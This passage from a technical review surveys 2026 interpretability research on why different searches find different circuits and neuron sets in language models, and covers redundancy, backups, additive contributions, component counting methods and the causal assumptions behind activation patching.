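The overlap also depends on how much the circuit has to reproduce. The researchers compared circuits that another search method, EdgePruning, found from different random seeds. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This fits the argument that more demanding questions have fewer possible answers.

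Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If an output is roughly a sum of many contributions, many different subsets will have nearly the same total. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the margin for "Mary" and nothing opposes them. Any one of them is then enough for "Mary" to win, even if the other nine are zero. Many low-overlap circuits can therefore exist without any backups.

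### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) draws a different conclusion from a similar variety of circuits. The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must predict "D". They made one set of prompts for each of four token-frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and a control set with a natural mix. They ran the edge-removal method ACDC three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

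Circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't show that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Edges found only in one band's circuit also helped on other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these misleading differences "phantom specialization".

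Their test can detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components in six of them. In those six, the same test found differences in both the edges and what the edges did. On the copying task, the test could still have missed very small effects or specialisation between features inside a component.

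A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections are kept when it is run. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected edge. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore seem to work because of connections that are not part of it.

These results are compatible with those of Chen, Jin and colleagues. Repeated searches can find circuits with different edges around a shared core, and penalizing overlap can make those circuits differ more. It remains uncertain whether the most dissimilar circuits perform the same intermediate steps.

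### Neurons that can each change an answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

The prompts required two steps, such as naming who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced neurons' activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the intermediate answer, then checked which of the two answers the model ranked higher.

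| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped by either of two subsets with no shared neurons | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was lower. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the data had been seen.

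Much of the pattern may arise because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose patching each neuron in a group of 12 lowers the margin by 1. At a margin of 2.5, any three neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the group can be divided into four non-overlapping sets that each suffice. At a margin of 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight from the group must overlap. The actual effects were close to additive, as a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects typically explained 84–90% of the variation.

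If patching either of two subsets makes the model switch from "Scar" to "Simba", then "Scar" depended on both subsets keeping their normal activations, as in an AND gate, so they are not duplicate causes of the original answer. Patching each subset is a separate way to produce "Simba", and neither patch was present in the original run.

A group of neurons can seem more specific than it is. In a further experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that the signal depended on the country.

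### How many components a prediction needs

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares how many components a prediction seems to need under different counting methods. A component here is one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head's output. The main model, which Oskin trained, has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and contains 46,080 components.

Oskin used direct logit attribution and counted how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total. The count depends on how the total is calculated. In a made-up example, two components contribute +6 and +4, 100 contribute +0.1 each, and another 100 contribute −0.1 each. The two largest components are enough to reach 90% of the signed sum, which is 10, but it takes 172 components to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values, which is 30.

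| Total to be explained | Value in the example | Components needed for 90% in the example | Median in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum, with signs | 10 | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 20 | 82 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 30 | 172 | 23,971 |

The medians come from 115 confident predictions. The absolute count is about 450 times the signed count, because the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net sum. Oskin argues that most of this opposition is a side effect of moving and organising information in the residual stream. A fixed linear function of a layer's input accounted for about three-quarters of what the layer added.

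The signed count is useful, but it does not show that the other components are irrelevant. In the example, the +0.1 contributions are unnecessary only because the −0.1 contributions cancel them. Removing only the +0.1 contributions would reduce the net sum to zero.

Oskin then tested the predictions by removing components in two ways:

- To find what a prediction cannot lose, Oskin removed the largest contributors in order until the answer changed. The median was 13 components. For 27% of predictions, no number of the 90% contributors was enough.
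- To find what is enough, Oskin kept a small set at the position being predicted, zeroed every other component there and let the remaining ones recompute. The search added components that supplied any member lacking its usual input, then discarded those it could do without. The median was 8 components.

The rest of the text was still processed normally, so eight components are not enough to run the whole model. But the choice of components matters, since eight random ones never produced the right token in 115 attempts, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7% of the time. In twelve models from other developers, the median set size ranged from 2 to 16 components, though the search failed on many predictions.

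Oskin also repeated the search from a random starting set. When both searches succeeded, the two resulting sets had an average overlap of 0.31 (shared components divided by all components in either set), compared with 0.0004 for random sets. About half of the pairs shared at least half their members, but a fifth had no components in common. For those predictions, at least two separate sets of components can each produce the token.

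The values that replace the other components can greatly affect such tests. When Oskin kept only the components identified by direct attribution, the prediction survived 33% of the time with the rest set to zero, 5% with them set to their average values and 3% with values from another input. Zeroing the rest removes their opposition to the prediction, so a small set can succeed more easily. The small sets found by searching may depend less on the replacement values. A related search found sets of 16 components when the rest were zero and 18 when the linear function stood in for the layers' normal output.

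### Whether the alternatives were active

Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backups. But running each circuit with everything else set to zero does not establish this. In the backup network, {B} passes the same test because zeroing A switches B on.

Oskin's evidence is closer to what is needed, because the original search starts with components that contributed to the token in the intact model. But the kept components recompute their activations, and a set found from a random start may include some that normally contribute little. Two sets with no components in common could therefore both be active causes, or one could be a backup.

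To distinguish simultaneous overdetermination from backup, researchers could measure what the members of each pair of separate sets contribute in the intact run. They could then hold each set at those activations while zeroing the other components. If both sets still produced the token, this would be the simultaneous overdetermination Mueller described. If one set contributed almost nothing until the other components were removed, it would be a backup. Existing results show that separate sets can produce the same output, but not how often both do so at once.

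### One mechanism, several causes or a choice of purpose

One response is that the network has a single mechanism and researchers are describing it in too much detail. If we replace A and B in the two-copy network with one variable, M, that is on when either unit is on, the network becomes X → M → Y, with no redundancy. This response fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' results well, because their circuits had different edges but interchangeable activations and a shared core. It is harder to apply to Oskin's separate sets without evidence that they perform the same steps.

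Merging units also loses information. In the backup network, a single variable for "D or B is on" would not show which of them produced the output. And a good match with a simple description does not prove that the network works that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for making such matches can succeed even on random networks.

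Another response is to list every cause. This is the natural choice for the two-copy network, where both units are on and either alone is enough. A list also suits contributions that add up, since it can include the size of each. It would apply to Oskin's separate sets if both are active, but not to Yavuz's, which are alternative ways of changing the answer. The list may also be long. When Oskin traced predictions back through the components that fed their main contributors, the median total was 736, or 1.6% of the model.

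*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors choosing explanations for a purpose. Researchers decide which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. After that, which explanation is best is a matter of fact, and if several tie, they should report them all. This explains why circuits change with the prompts, the replacement values and how closely they must match the full model. The paper adds that anyone who believes in one true mechanism still needs evidence that singles it out.

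Some answers are better than others for a given purpose. For example, if the purpose is to identify what caused a particular output, {B} is the wrong answer for the backup network, even if it is small and faithful.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state what must be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure reflects the property of interest. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

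Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a measure such as faithfulness instead of arguing separately that the evidence identified the mechanism. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a further sample of 30 papers, but this is weaker evidence because the two people who assessed those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details.

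For the two-copy network, a paper that proposed {A} would have to state its assumption that no other pathway can produce Y. Ablating A alone would disprove that assumption, because the network would still produce Y.
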